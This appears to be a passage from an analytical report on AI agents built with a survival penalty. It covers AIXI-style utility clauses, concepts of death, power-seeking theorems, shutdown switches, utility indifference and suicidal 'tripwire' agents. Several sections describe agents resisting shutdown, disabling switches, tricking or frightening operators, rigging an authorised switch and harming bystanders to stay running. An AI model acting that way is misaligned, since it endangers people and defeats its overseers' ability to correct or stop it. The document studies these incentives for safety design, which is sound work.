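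*The ecology of human fear* mentions that clinical researchers divide fear into felt apprehension, bodily arousal and attempts at avoidance. A hard-coded survival penalty gives the agent a motive for avoidance but provides neither apprehension nor arousal. Engineers could add a counterpart to arousal by having the agent check its sensors more often when its estimate of danger rises. The "intrinsic fear" network of Lipton and colleagues is closer to a threat detector than the penalty is, because it learns to recognise when a disaster is approaching.

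On LeDoux's definition, the clause supplies even less of what fear requires, because multiplying a number by zero gives no reason to think that the agent feels anything. In the undated essay *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Fisher observes that his vacuum cleaner returns to its charger without any sign of panic. He thinks that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that it must cease to exist one day, but would fear this only if it also had feelings.

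LeDoux thinks the feeling of fear comes from interpreting a situation as dangerous to oneself, which raises another difficulty for a Cartesian agent. The penalised agent interprets the situation as dangerous to a certain computer. Even if it were conscious, its experience might resemble that of someone who fears for a valuable vase when a child runs towards it.

### What it takes to have a concept of death

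Psychologists who study how children come to understand death divide the concept into components. Monsó (2019), in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, lists seven:

| Component | What a person who has it understands |
|---|---|
| Non-functionality | Death ends the functions of body and mind |
| Irreversibility | The dead do not come back to life |
| Universality | All living things die, and only living things |
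| Personal mortality | I will die too |
| Inevitability | Nobody can put death off for ever |
| Causality | Death results from a breakdown of bodily functions |
| Unpredictability | Nobody can know the exact time of a death in advance |

Children take about ten years on average to master all this. Very young children tend to think of death as reversible, like sleep or illness. We credit children with some understanding of death long before they are ten, so Monsó argues that the concept comes in degrees and that we should ask what the least demanding version is.

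*Death is common, so is understanding it* (Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró, 2020) defends a minimal concept of death with only the first two components. A creature has this concept if it can, with some reliability, classify some dead individuals as dead. That means it expects them to do what living beings of their kind do, notices that they don't, and stops expecting them to do so again. The other components are unnecessary because the meaning of a death doesn't depend on them. If we discovered that some people live forever, the news that Smith had died would still mean that Smith had permanently lost the functions of a living person.

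An animal can recognise corpses without understanding death. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to oleic acid, which dead ants give off. If an experimenter sprays a live ant with oleic acid, the others carry it out too, even though it is moving. Rats will bury an anaesthetised companion or a piece of wood if it smells of the chemicals in decaying flesh. Monsó counts these as cases of discrimination without a concept, since the animals respond rigidly to one cue and cannot correct the mistake. *Mortality Awareness* lists learning, flexibility and independence from any particular cue among the signs of a more thoughtful reaction.

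The most famous animal case, an orca nicknamed Tahlequah who carried her dead calf for 17 days and more than 1,000 miles, is harder to interpret. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró treat this as evidence of attachment, not of a concept of death. A mother might carry a calf because she has not grasped that it is dead, or she might know and still be unable to leave it, as human parents sometimes want to hold a stillborn baby. They add that an orca who swam away from the body might have understood the death equally well. This seems right, but she could also have swum away because she had lost interest in the calf, so neither reaction shows, without other evidence, whether an orca understands death.

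The psychologists Sarah Brosnan and Jennifer Vonk set a higher standard for understanding death. They argue that we can observe dying and dead bodies but not death itself, so an animal would have to reason about something it cannot perceive. It would also need to understand that things can cease to exist and that their absence can be permanent. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró reply that this describes how people in modern Western societies encounter death, as an absence after someone takes the body away, whereas a wild animal encounters a body that is broken beyond repair. To grasp irreversibility, they say, the animal only has to replace its expectations about that body, which does not require thinking about the distant future.

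Their reply is convincing about the deaths of others, but it leaves open how many species have the concept, and they decline to name any. Other researchers are more cautious. Gonçalves and Carvalho, for example, think great apes are the most likely to have something like the human concept, but that this has not yet been proven.

The minimal concept of death leaves out personal mortality, so a creature can have it without suspecting that it will die. A penalised AIXI that has watched animals, people and machines stop working could therefore have the concept, and christopherj may have conceded too much in describing an agent with no understanding of death. The agent still lacks the belief that it can die, and fear of one's own death seems to require at least that belief.

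### Three agents and four offers

Almost any agent that predicts the consequences will refuse to drop an anvil on its computer, so the anvil reveals little about the agent's reasons. Offers in which survival, function and the named computer come apart are more useful. Consider three agents that operate a telescope:

- The clause agent wants stars catalogued and has the hardware clause. It predicts that an anvil would break its computer, but wrongly expects to go on working afterwards.
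- The reward agent has no survival penalty. It receives a reward of 1 whenever anybody catalogues a star, and it correctly predicts that its percepts and rewards would stop if its computer broke.
- The self-modelling agent has no survival penalty either. It wants stars catalogued, and its model of the world includes the machine that does its own reasoning and shows what would destroy that machine.

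Each agent would catalogue 100 stars if left alone. Without it, a technician would manage 20. The engineers then make four offers:

1. **Backup.** They scrap the computer and restart the agent, with all its memories, on a faster one that will catalogue 110 stars.
2. **Paralysis.** They permanently cut every cable that carries the agent's commands, but leave its computer, camera and reward signal working.
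3. **Copy.** A perfect copy has been running on a faster computer for an hour. They scrap the original and let the copy catalogue 110 stars.
4. **News.** They delete the clause and tell the agent so, then offer one extra star if it drops an anvil on its computer.

The agents give these outcomes the following values:

| Outcome | Clause agent | Reward agent | Self-modelling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
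| Left alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Destroyed, with no replacement | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Backup | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Paralysis | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Copy | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| Anvil, after the clause has gone | 101 | 0 | 21 |

The clause agent refuses the backup, although it would lose nothing that the other two agents value. The clause makes it avoid a temporary shutdown as if it were death, the reverse of young children's belief that death is a kind of sleep. Fisher asks why an AI would fear being turned off "if it had confidence in being booted up again". The clause agent would refuse however confident it was. The reward agent accepts if it thinks the restart is more than about 91 per cent likely to work. The self-modelling agent's threshold is slightly lower, at about 89 per cent, because the technician would still catalogue some stars if the restart failed.

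All three agents refuse paralysis, but they rank it differently against destruction. The self-modelling agent is indifferent between the two because it can't help the catalogue in either state. The clause agent much prefers paralysis because the named computer is still running. The reward agent also prefers paralysis, but only because it still collects rewards for the technician's work. If the engineers also cut the reward signal, this agent receives zero reward forever, which by the equivalence theorem has the same value as death.

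The reward agent and the self-modelling agent respond differently to the copy. After an hour of separate experience, the original and the copy have different histories, and the original predicts that its own will end. The reward agent refuses because it gets no reward from the copy's success. The self-modelling agent accepts because the catalogue will be longer. Both agents have the same facts but score different things, so the refusal doesn't show that the reward agent understands death better. Many people would refuse too, and philosophers disagree about whether they would be making a mistake.

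Removing the clause changes only the clause agent's behavior. Once the clause is gone, that agent will drop an anvil on its computer for a single star, because its beliefs never gave it a reason not to. The other agents relied on predictions about what would follow, which haven't changed. If the engineers lied and the clause is still in place, the clause agent won't drop the anvil, because it calculates with the utility function it has, whatever anyone tells it about that function.

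The self-modelling agent understands death best and is least attached to its own survival, so an agent can understand death in detail without being strongly averse to it. An agent can also be strongly averse to something very like death while misunderstanding its own case, as the clause agent does.

### Reasoning about death without representing it

Martin and colleagues had agents like the reward agent in mind when they concluded that an agent can reason about death effectively without explicitly representing it. If "effectively" means choosing well, the table supports their conclusion. The reward agent avoids the anvil and accepts a reliable backup without any special term for dying. It only needs correct probabilities that its percepts will stop.

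That is less than a concept of death. The reward agent does not need to classify anyone else as dead, or to know that the same kinds of damage stop machines in general. It could grasp something like personal mortality and irreversibility in its own case without having even Monsó's minimal concept of death, which concerns other individuals. The clause agent could have that minimal concept without grasping personal mortality.

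Cyan could not imagine what it is like not to exist, but knew that death would mean no more learning or acting, and thought that an AI needed to know only this. (Monsó likewise doubts that any of us can fully imagine the end of our own consciousness.) Bensinger replied that an agent with a sound picture of itself can also consider a world that goes on without it. By contrast, he argued, when one of AIXI's programs halts, this is more like a prediction that everything ends, including AIXI.

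Cyan objected that AIXI's programs can model whole universes, including states that do not contain AIXI. This is a good answer about beliefs, since a program can go on simulating the laboratory after it has printed its last percept. But an agent that maximises reward has no use for that part of the simulation. In the table, the reward agent gives its own destruction a value of 0 and the self-modelling agent gives it 20, because the self-modelling agent also counts the stars the technician will catalogue.

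In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia claims that the fear matters more than the reason for it, as long as the fear guides behaviour. Bensinger replies that a fear without sound beliefs behind it would generalise badly. He is referring to Xia's simulated hell, which works by planting a false belief, whereas the hardware clause does not plant one.

His broader complaint still applies, because the designer has to add a memory clause to the hardware clause, and perhaps another for the cables between machines. The self-modelling agent needs none of these additions. It can work out from one model which events would stop it from doing its job and which are harmless, so it does not waste effort resisting a restart. For an engineer, the main benefit of understanding death would be that the agent could recognise dangers and false alarms that nobody had listed.

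### Comparisons with belief in an afterlife

Some commenters on Bensinger's post thought he was holding AIXI to a standard that people do not meet. Gunnar_Zarncke argued that humans do not grasp death any more deeply than AIXI does, since small children underestimate dangers and adults often come to believe in an afterlife. Bensinger answered that if adults understood death no better than AIXI, they would routinely drop real anvils on their heads.

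Houshalter replied that AIXI would not necessarily drop the anvil. It merely cannot believe that its input will ever stop, and Houshalter thought that most people believe the same about themselves, since they expect some kind of afterlife. Houshalter gave no figures, but many people who expect their experience to continue after death still take care when crossing a road.

Monsó's analysis helps to explain why people who believe in life after death have a concept of death. A Christian who expects her mind to survive still believes that her bodily functions will end for good. Someone who believes in reincarnation expects to return in another body, so the functions of the first body do not come back. Both can discuss a death with an atheist and agree on most of what has happened. But all three would think that someone who believed *every* function of body and mind survived death was confused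 about what death is.

The clause agent is somewhere between the believer and the confused person. It accepts that its computer will stop for good, just as the believer accepts that the body will. But it expects to go on cataloguing stars in the same observatory without a computer, which is a much stranger belief than an afterlife in another world. In the example, it even accepts that cutting its cables would leave it helpless, yet expects to be free to work after complete destruction. Bensinger compared AIXI to people who think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but total destruction of the brain releases it.

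The comparison supports christopherj in one respect. If believers avoid danger although they expect to survive death, their caution cannot rest entirely on a belief that death is the end. Some of it may come from expecting pain or wanting to stay with their families. Some probably comes from defensive reactions that work whatever a person believes, and these play roughly the role that christopherj gave to the clause.

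### Lost reward and the badness of death

The reward agent avoids death only because it would miss out on the 100 units it expects to receive. This closely matches what philosophers call the deprivation account. Thomas Nagel argued in *Death* (1970) that death is bad for a person because it takes away the good things that more life would have contained, not because being dead is unpleasant. On this view, a death that deprives someone of fifty good years is usually worse than one that deprives them of a week.

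Two of Nagel's remarks fit the reward agent much better than the clause agent. He thought almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now and dying twenty years later without waking. The clause agent is not indifferent to the corresponding choice, because a computer left running idle still satisfies the clause. Nagel also saw no misfortune in a temporary suspension of life that did not shorten a person's conscious lifespan. A backup offers such a suspension, but the clause agent refuses it.

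Nagel thought that experience is good in itself, beyond the pleasures and pains it contains, so life can be worth living even when the bad parts outweigh the good ones. We could represent this in a reward maximiser by adding a positive constant to the reward in every cycle, which makes the agent value a longer life.

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus argued that death is not bad for the person who dies, because everything good or bad consists in sensation and death ends sensation. He added that we no longer exist when death is present. The reward agent's calculation is consistent with this argument, since it contains no bad percept for being dead. The agent still avoids death because it compares the total rewards of a longer and a shorter life before either has happened. This does not refute Epicurus, because the calculation predicts what the agent will choose, while his claim was about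 whether anyone is worse off after death.

An Epicurean agent would need a different way of scoring lives. Epicurus wrote that a wise person chooses the most pleasant time rather than the longest, just as they choose the most pleasant food rather than the largest portion. One way to formalise this is to score a life by its average reward per cycle. A life of 10 cycles with a reward of 1 in each would then score the same as a life of 1,000 such cycles, and the agent would give up no reward to live the longer one.

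Monsó reports that Cigman, Rollin and others think a painless death harms an animal less, or not at all, if the animal has no concept of death, but Regan, Bradley and others think it can harm the animal fully. The deprivation account supports the second view, because a creature can lose future goods without being able to think about the loss. Applying this to the reward agent would also require showing that its rewards are good *for it*, not just numbers it maximises.

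A fixed penalty $K$ makes failure worse than deprivation, the loss of all future reward, so an agent with nothing good ahead of it still has a reason to survive. Humans seem to have a counterpart, since someone who expects little from the future will usually still jump out of the way of a car. LeDoux's defensive survival circuits could explain this, because they respond to a threat without first estimating the value of the years ahead. But these circuits respond to signs of danger, so a person may freeze on a glass floor that is safe. The penalty applies to the failure itself, so an agent that correctly judged the floor safe would walk across it.

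The multiplier that cancels a whole history is harder to match with anything in human life. Most people do not think that dying at eighty wipes out the value of the years before it. Leo Tolstoy came close in *A Confession*, where he asked whether his life had any meaning that his inevitable death would not destroy. For a time he could find no reason to do one thing rather than another. An agent with a whole-history clause and no deadline likewise has no reason to prefer one action over another if its computer is certain to fail.

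Neither kind of penalty reproduces dread. *Suffering due to self-needs* treats survival as a long-term desire that can be frustrated like any other, and argues that a threat to the self directly causes suffering in creatures like us. A person who spends a year expecting to die and then recovers has still had a terrible year. If the clause agent faces a 10 per cent risk of failure and survives, it still has all 100 of its units, less whatever it used on precautions.

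Epicurus argued mainly against dread of this kind. He thought suffering in advance over death was pointless because death would cause no pain when it came. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró mention a more recent suggestion that natural selection may have worked against animals learning that death is inevitable, because the resulting fear would have made them less fit. A designer who wants an agent to avoid destruction does not need to build in that suffering, since a penalty can affect the agent's choices without making any moment of its existence worse.

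## Whether the penalty makes the agent dangerous to others

christopherj's claim that the agent's fear would be "genocidally dangerous" needs three premises:

1. Other people raise the chance that the named computer will fail.
2. The agent can lower that chance by harming them.
3. Nothing else in the agent's utility function outweighs what it gains by doing so.

People can break computers or switch them off, but they also repair them. Suppose the named computer has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing through accident or sabotage while technicians look after it, and a 5 per cent chance without them. An agent that can't do its own repairs has a strong reason to keep the technicians alive. The first premise becomes true only when the agent can replace them, for example with robots that cut the risk to 0.01 per cent.

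In some environments the first two premises hold by design. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a simulation in which six agents gather resources for shared projects, and every ten turns the simulation removes the agent that has contributed least. Reducing a rival's contribution helps an agent survive as much as increasing its own, so agents have an incentive to sabotage each other. The conflict comes from ranking the agents against each other and would disappear if the simulation removed only agents that fell below a fixed standard.

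An attack can also fail, and people who survive one will probably try to destroy the attacker. If a successful attack raises an agent's chance of survival from 0.999 to 0.9999 and a failed one lowers it to 0.5, attacking is worthwhile only if the attack has at least a 99.8 per cent chance of success. An agent that is already fairly safe therefore needs overwhelming power before attacking makes it safer.

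### How much harm the agent will accept

If the agent does have that power, and its ordinary utility has already reached its upper limit of 1, the only thing left to improve is the computer's chance of survival. Harming the people nearby would raise that chance from 0.999 to 0.9999, which increases expected utility by 0.0009 under the hardware clause. The gain is tiny, but harming them does not lower the agent's utility in any other way, so the agent does it, and christopherj is right in this case.

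The result changes if harm lowers the agent's utility by some amount $h$. Let $p$ be the computer's present chance of survival and $p'$ the chance after the harm. If the clause multiplies the cost along with everything else, the agent causes the harm when:

$$p'(1-h) > p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad h < 1 - \frac{p}{p'}$$

In the example, the agent's choice changes when the penalty for each death it causes is about 0.0009. If the designer sets that penalty at 0.001, the agent kills nobody. If the penalty is one billionth, the agent will accept up to about 900,000 deaths for an extra 0.09 percentage points of safety. Whether the danger reaches the scale christopherj had in mind can depend entirely on this number.

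It also matters whether the cost still counts when the computer fails. Under the formula above it doesn't, because the clause cancels the bad along with the good. A designer could instead subtract $h$ after the multiplication, so that the agent causes the harm only when $h$ is less than $p' - p$:

| Survival chance before and after the harm | Highest cost accepted if failure cancels it | Highest cost accepted if it always counts |
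|---|---|---|
| 0.999 to 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The worrying case is in the last row, where an agent that is almost certain to lose its computer will give up half its utility to double a tiny chance of survival, since it expects to lose nearly everything anyway. Subtracting the sacrificed utility outside the clause removes most of the incentive to make that trade.

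Because the clause names a particular computer, the agent also can't become safer by the harmless method of running on other machines. It can only make the named computer more robust or remove whatever threatens it.

### What the power-seeking theorems add

Many researchers expect even agents with no survival penalty to come into conflict with people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of this expectation in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied which actions are optimal for most reward functions in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. They define "most" by shuffling which state gets which reward and counting the shuffled versions for which an action is optimal.

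Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If it cares only about its long-run average reward and the ten rewards all differ, shutdown is the best destination in only one tenth of the ways to assign those rewards to the states. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind (Corollary 6.14) and applied it to Pac-Man. They kept the rules of the game but varied the reward function, and found that most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death, because a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes.

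They defined the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy for reward function $R$, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can't affect. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there forever has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

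christopherj's agent has a reason to avoid shutdown if its ordinary utility is positive, because its designer scored failure at zero. We can conclude this without counting reward functions. The theorems show that many agents without such a penalty would avoid shutdown too, which makes the penalty look less unusual, but they don't establish that avoiding shutdown leads to harming people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. Their results also cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, although *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites extensions to some suboptimal policies and to agents with learned goals.

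The philosopher David Thorstad bases his main objection on the gap between self-preservation and catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In this report's terms, he doubts the third premise.

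Thorstad's objection is a strong reply to anyone who infers catastrophe from the usefulness of power alone. It is less reassuring about the capped agent, which has no competing values unless its designer supplies them. Thorstad argues that advanced systems may well have such values, and reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A chat answer is weak evidence of what a system would do, but this one illustrates how agents trained on human writing may start with more moral constraints than AIXI with an edited utility function.

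He also uses the counting method to reach the odd conclusion that designers could make agents harmless by telling them about "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland replaced the single shutdown state, the theorems would imply that most reward functions favour it. If a sensible agent would in fact value Dreamland no more than shutdown, then counting states is also a poor guide to how it values shutdown.

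A penalised agent has a reason to distinguish retiring to Dreamland from being shut down, because its computer keeps running in Dreamland. Once its utility has reached the limit, it could retire there without losing utility, provided its achievements last and someone else would guard the computer at least as well. That might be easier to arrange than persuading it to accept shutdown.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Thorstad and the theorems. It finds something "importantly right" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no instrumental goal of this kind can rank all of an agent's options. The idea's predictions are more likely to hold for agents that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an attack had to be almost certain to succeed.

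### Agents that can let go

An agent that preserves itself only to complete a task has no further use for survival once the task is over. A robot sent to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it delivers the coffee, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* notes, although an agent with broader goals would need to survive for much longer. The coffee robot can also step aside if a better robot will do the job. An agent of this kind may still be dangerous while it is working, like Omohundro's chess player.

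An ordinary robot has no more reason to resist anyone once it finishes its task. A robot with the whole-history clause still does, because the delivery counts for nothing if the computer fails a year after the coffee arrives. It therefore becomes the capped agent when it finishes its task. A deadline would end this motive, and so would a clause that cancels only future utility.

V_V, in a comment on Bensinger's post, wanted an agent that would destroy itself only for a good cause, such as crashing its spaceship into an asteroid to deflect it from Earth. Suppose the ship carries the named computer, and that saving Earth would raise the agent's utility from 1 to 10,000. If the crash is certain to destroy the computer, the multiplier makes the crash worth 0, and the agent lets the asteroid hit Earth. If the computer has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, the crash is worth 10 and the agent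 goes ahead. A designer would not want the decision to depend on such a small difference in the chance of survival. With a fixed penalty $K$ instead of the multiplier, the agent sacrifices itself whenever $K$ is below 9,999, even if it has no chance of surviving.

Reluctance to face danger can also keep an agent from doing ordinary work. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* includes a test in which agents with no coded survival penalty had to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o often stopped at the edge or turned back, while Gemini and Claude models kept heading for the treasure.

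Peterdjones argued in the same discussion that some risk of self-destruction is acceptable. People could drive more carefully than they do, but at a cost they apparently don't think worth paying, and designers could likewise aim for an "actuarial optimum". For instance, if the computer costs $1 million to replace, a precaution that cuts the yearly risk of losing it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent saves $9,000 a year on average, and a sensible owner would pay no more than that. A fixed penalty equal to the replacement cost would give the agent the same limit. Under the multiplier, an agent with $1 billion of utility at stake would pay about $9 million. (Bensinger replied to Peterdjones that a foolish agent also wastes time and intellectual effort, which an owner could include in the replacement cost.)

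Peterdjones contrasted this with the risk from a dangerous superintelligence, which we would want as close to zero as possible. If that is right, a designer should usually prefer an agent that is somewhat too careless with its own computer over one somewhat too willing to defend it.

### Switching the agent off

The literal clause treats switching the computer off like destroying it, so the operators are among the threats to the agent, and it has a reason to disable the switch or stop them from reaching it. This would be true even if they meant no harm and only planned to close the laboratory for good.

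The obvious repair is an exemption that leaves $C$ at 1 when an authorised operator switches the computer off. But an exempted shutdown needs a value too. Suppose the agent has earned 90 and would earn another 10 by carrying on, while an authorised shutdown lets it keep the 90:

| Computer's chance of survival | Carry on | Shutdown without the exemption | Shutdown with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
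| 0.999 | 99.9 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 90 |

When the computer is in good condition, the agent still resists shutdown because it would lose the remaining 10. But the exemption reduces what is at stake from 99.9 to 9.9, so the agent would accept much less harm to prevent the shutdown.

When the computer is likely to fail, the agent does better if it is switched off, because it then keeps the reward it has accumulated. If the operators don't switch it off, it has an incentive to trick them into doing so, or to frighten them into it by behaving badly. For the capped agent, immediate shutdown would be the best option, since it is worth 1 and even attacking its neighbours is worth only 0.9999. The exemption therefore removes its incentive to attack them, as long as someone is willing to switch it off.

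The agent could also use the exemption as insurance. In an earlier example, an agent that had earned 90 could choose between a safe gain of 10 and a gamble with even chances of gaining 30 or destroying its computer. The whole-history clause made it decline the gamble. If it can rig the authorised switch to trip just before the computer breaks, losing the gamble leaves it with 90 instead of 0. The gamble is then worth 105 on average, against 100 for the safe option, so the agent accepts. To prevent this, the designer would have to specify who may press the switch and for what reasons, and the agent would look for gaps in that definition too.

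### Making the agent indifferent

Exempting shutdown from the penalty fails because the agent still values shutdown either more or less than continuing to run. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong proposed making the two values equal. He imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard ready to blow it up if it turns against people. Normally the AI would begin by seizing the explosives or the guard. If it doesn't care whether the explosives go off, seizing them needlessly complicates its plans, so it will probably leave them alone and the guard can still stop it.

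To achieve this, Armstrong links the explosives to a random event $X$, such as a quantum measurement. If $X = 1$ they almost certainly explode, and if $X = 0$ they don't. For any history up to that moment, let $E_1$ and $E_0$ be the sets of possible worlds that follow from each result, and let $\bar U$ be the average utility of a set. The new utility function $v$ equals the old one, $u$, except in worlds where $X = 1$:

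$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - \bar U(E_1) + \bar U(E_0)$$

If the agent expects 99.9 when nothing explodes and 0 when the explosives go off, the formula adds 99.9 to every world where $X = 1$. Both outcomes then average 99.9. Armstrong proved that, until $X$ happens, the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an explosion.

With the hardware clause, the designer would have to apply this correction after multiplying by $C$, or the clause would cancel it. The agent would then still guard its computer against anvils and saboteurs but have no reason to fight over the switch. That is close to what most designers would want, although the danger argument still applies to people who threaten the computer in any other way.

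An indifferent agent has no reason to keep the explosives in working order, and would dismantle them if it could use the parts. The theorem also stops applying once $X$ has happened. From then on, the correction adds the same amount to all remaining possibilities, so the agent again prefers those in which it survives. During any delay between the signal and the explosion, it would have a reason and an opportunity to stop the explosion.

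Armstrong also noted that if the agent discovers in advance that $X = 0$ is impossible, the formula requires dividing zero by zero, which is one reason to use a quantum measurement. He thought that people probably can't sort all possible worlds by their history, and that leaving this to the AI is potentially dangerous. Finally, an agent that rewrites its utility function would probably keep the indifference, but it would have a reason to drop it if, for example, someone else threatened to blow up indifferent agents.

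### Agents that prefer to end themselves

Martin and colleagues considered making an agent prefer death rather than merely be indifferent to it. Their theorem on negative rewards implies that an agent with rewards between −1 and 0 prefers death to any other outcome. An agent that receives −0.1 in a cycle when it works and −1 when it doesn't has a reason to work, but it would rather stop existing. Its designers could keep it working by denying it the means to destroy itself. If it became clever enough to get around their restrictions, it would use its abilities to end its life rather than improve itself further.

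Making an agent suicidal has been tentatively proposed as a "tripwire" against uncontrolled growth in intelligence. Other tripwires require designers to define a forbidden act and detect it, and a very capable agent may evade the definition. A suicidal agent needs no such definition because its goal is to trigger the tripwire.

Martin and colleagues acknowledged that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to die is a significant design challenge. The danger argument applies in reverse to such an agent, which may gain by harming people who prolong its existence by repairing it or restoring it from backups. It might also choose a method that kills bystanders, or threaten people until they destroy it. A suicidal AIXI could become more reckless over time, because surviving real danger makes it more confident that it is safe, and several failed attempts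 might convince it that only something drastic would work.

The tripwire's timing is also uncertain, because it triggers when the agent finds a way to die, which may be before or after the agent becomes dangerous. A simple robot near a cliff might jump off on its first day, while a well-guarded system could gain dangerous abilities long before it found a way to destroy itself.

### An experiment with a drive to survive

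In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) tried to measure whether agents built to survive behave worse as danger increases. They had three agents play a text adventure. Two were neural networks that estimated the chance of surviving each available action. An evolutionary method called NEAT improved the structure and connections of one, and a statistical method called stochastic variational inference (SVI) trained the other. The third agent was GPT-4o.

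Another instance of GPT-4o wrote the story. In each scene it offered four actions, decided which of them the player would survive, and scored their ethics on a scale where love earned 100, neutral behaviour 50, and cruelty or selfishness 0. The agents played 500 scenes at each of three increasing levels of danger, training after each level, and then played 300 test scenes that mixed the levels. The two networks received the ethical scores among their inputs, but training rewarded only accurate predictions of survival.

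The abstract reports that agents turned to unethical behaviour as danger increased. The published correlations don't support this. In the table, a positive figure in the middle column means that choices became more ethical as danger rose, and $p$ is the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance:

| Agent | Ethics and danger | Prediction error and danger |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.07 ($p$ = 0.20) | 0.05 ($p$ = 0.36) |
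| SVI | 0.03 ($p$ = 0.61) | 0.51 ($p$ < 0.001) |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 ($p$ = 0.049) | −0.60 ($p$ < 0.001) |

No agent became measurably less ethical, and GPT-4o, if anything, became slightly more ethical. Cruel choices correlated with lower survival for both the SVI agent (−0.20) and GPT-4o (−0.22). The best evidence that bad behaviour helped comes from the SVI agent, whose exploitation (0.15) and apathy (0.12) correlated with higher survival. These correlations are weak, and Waldner and Miikkulainen tested 21 in total, of which about one in 20 would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. They are more cautious in their discussion than in the abstract, calling the behaviour "ethically unpredictable" and attributing it to the SVI agent's poor model of its world.

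Any conflict would be hard to interpret because the scoring was meant to give self-preserving behaviour low marks. An agent that ran from a fire could lose ethics points without hurting anyone. The same language model also wrote the scenes, determined who survived and graded the choices, so the results partly reflect how that model relates virtue to danger.

The study bears only loosely on coded penalties. The agents didn't learn by reinforcement, and death ended one game and another then began. They also had no ordinary task to weigh against survival, so they most resemble the capped agent, except that they had no reliable way to make themselves safer by harming others. A closer test would give agents a task and a coded penalty, place bystanders nearby who slightly raise the risk of failure, and measure how harm to the bystanders changes with the size of the penalty.
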